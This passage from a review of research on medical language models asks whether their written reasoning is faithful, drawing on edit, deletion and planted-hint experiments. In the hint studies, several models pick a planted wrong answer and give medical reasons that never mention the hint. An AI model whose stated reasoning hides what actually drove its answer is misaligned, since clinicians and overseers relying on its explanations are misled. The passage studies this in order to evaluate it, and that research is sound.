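| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |

Medical training did not reliably help. Neither the reasoning nor the answer responded in 68% of cases for Med42-8B, 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 96% for BioMistral-7B, though BioMistral's explanations were very short.

The 72.9% is not the share of unfaithful explanations, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good explanation can also leave out a detail that doesn't matter, such as a new age for a patient whose treatment would be the same at any age. When the reasoning was edited, the models could still see the question, so they could repair a missing step or solve the problem again. The results show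 that these models seldom needed the exact text they had written, but do not rule out that they used it the first time.

### Deleting the evidence

Another approach is to delete the evidence an explanation cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer (21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones).

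Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterward. A simpler explanation is that correct answers tend to have more support. In the adrenal question, the high blood pressure, the mass and the metanephrines all point to the same tumor. A model could use all three and still choose phenoxybenzamine when one is missing. When a model answers wrongly, it often only slightly favors that answer, so any small change can alter it. Some of the 23.3% is probably also chance variation. When the researchers asked an unchanged question ten times, about 12% of the answers differed from the usual one, averaged over the six models.

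*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models had to quote a passage from the question in each reasoning step, and the researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time. This changed the answer about 10% of the time.

The accuracy figures don't support the paper's conclusion that deletions helped more often than they hurt, or the statement in a review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), that they helped about as often as they hurt. For ChatGPT, the figures imply that deletions spoiled about 5% of its 92 right answers and corrected about a third of its eight wrong ones, so harm was more common overall, and average accuracy fell by two points.

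### Planting a hint

Planted hints give clearer evidence of whether explanations are faithful, because the researchers know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, and instead gave medical reasons for choices that the hint had usually caused.

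The written reasons may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that reasoning written after a hint could influence the answer even when it never mentioned the hint. For example, the hint may lead a model to write an argument for option B, and that argument may make the model more likely to choose B. The reasoning would then be part of the cause, but it would omit the hint that led to it.

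None of these studies compared a model trained on clinicians' rationales with one trained on the same cases without them. It is therefore unknown whether such training makes explanations more faithful or only more convincing. Training can at least make a model depend on its reasoning, as Dukre and colleagues found by giving their image model rationales from the wrong task.

### When a checkable explanation is enough

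Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, but they point out that it may still be useful to a reader. For example, a surgeon can look up whether labetalol can raise blood pressure in a patient with a pheochromocytoma. If it can, that is a good reason to avoid the drug, however the model arrived at its recommendation. ConfiDx's explanations suit this kind of checking well because a doctor can compare each one with a published criterion and the patient's chart.

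This defense works when the reader can verify each step and the steps are enough to justify the answer. Patients usually can't verify the steps. In a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, five physicians saw clear differences in quality among three models' answers to health questions, while ten laypeople rated the answers about equally.

An expert can also check every stated reason and still miss what the explanation leaves out. Suppose a referral letter wrongly names asthma, and the model bases its answer on the letter but cites only the patient's cough and wheeze. Both findings are real, so the explanation passes the check. The doctor may then treat the model's answer as a second opinion confirming the letter, even though the model only repeated the letter's diagnosis.

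A sound argument about one patient also does not show how the model will treat the next. To find out whether a model relies too heavily on age, or on a phrase that only one clinic uses, a hospital has to change the age or the phrase and see whether the answer changes.
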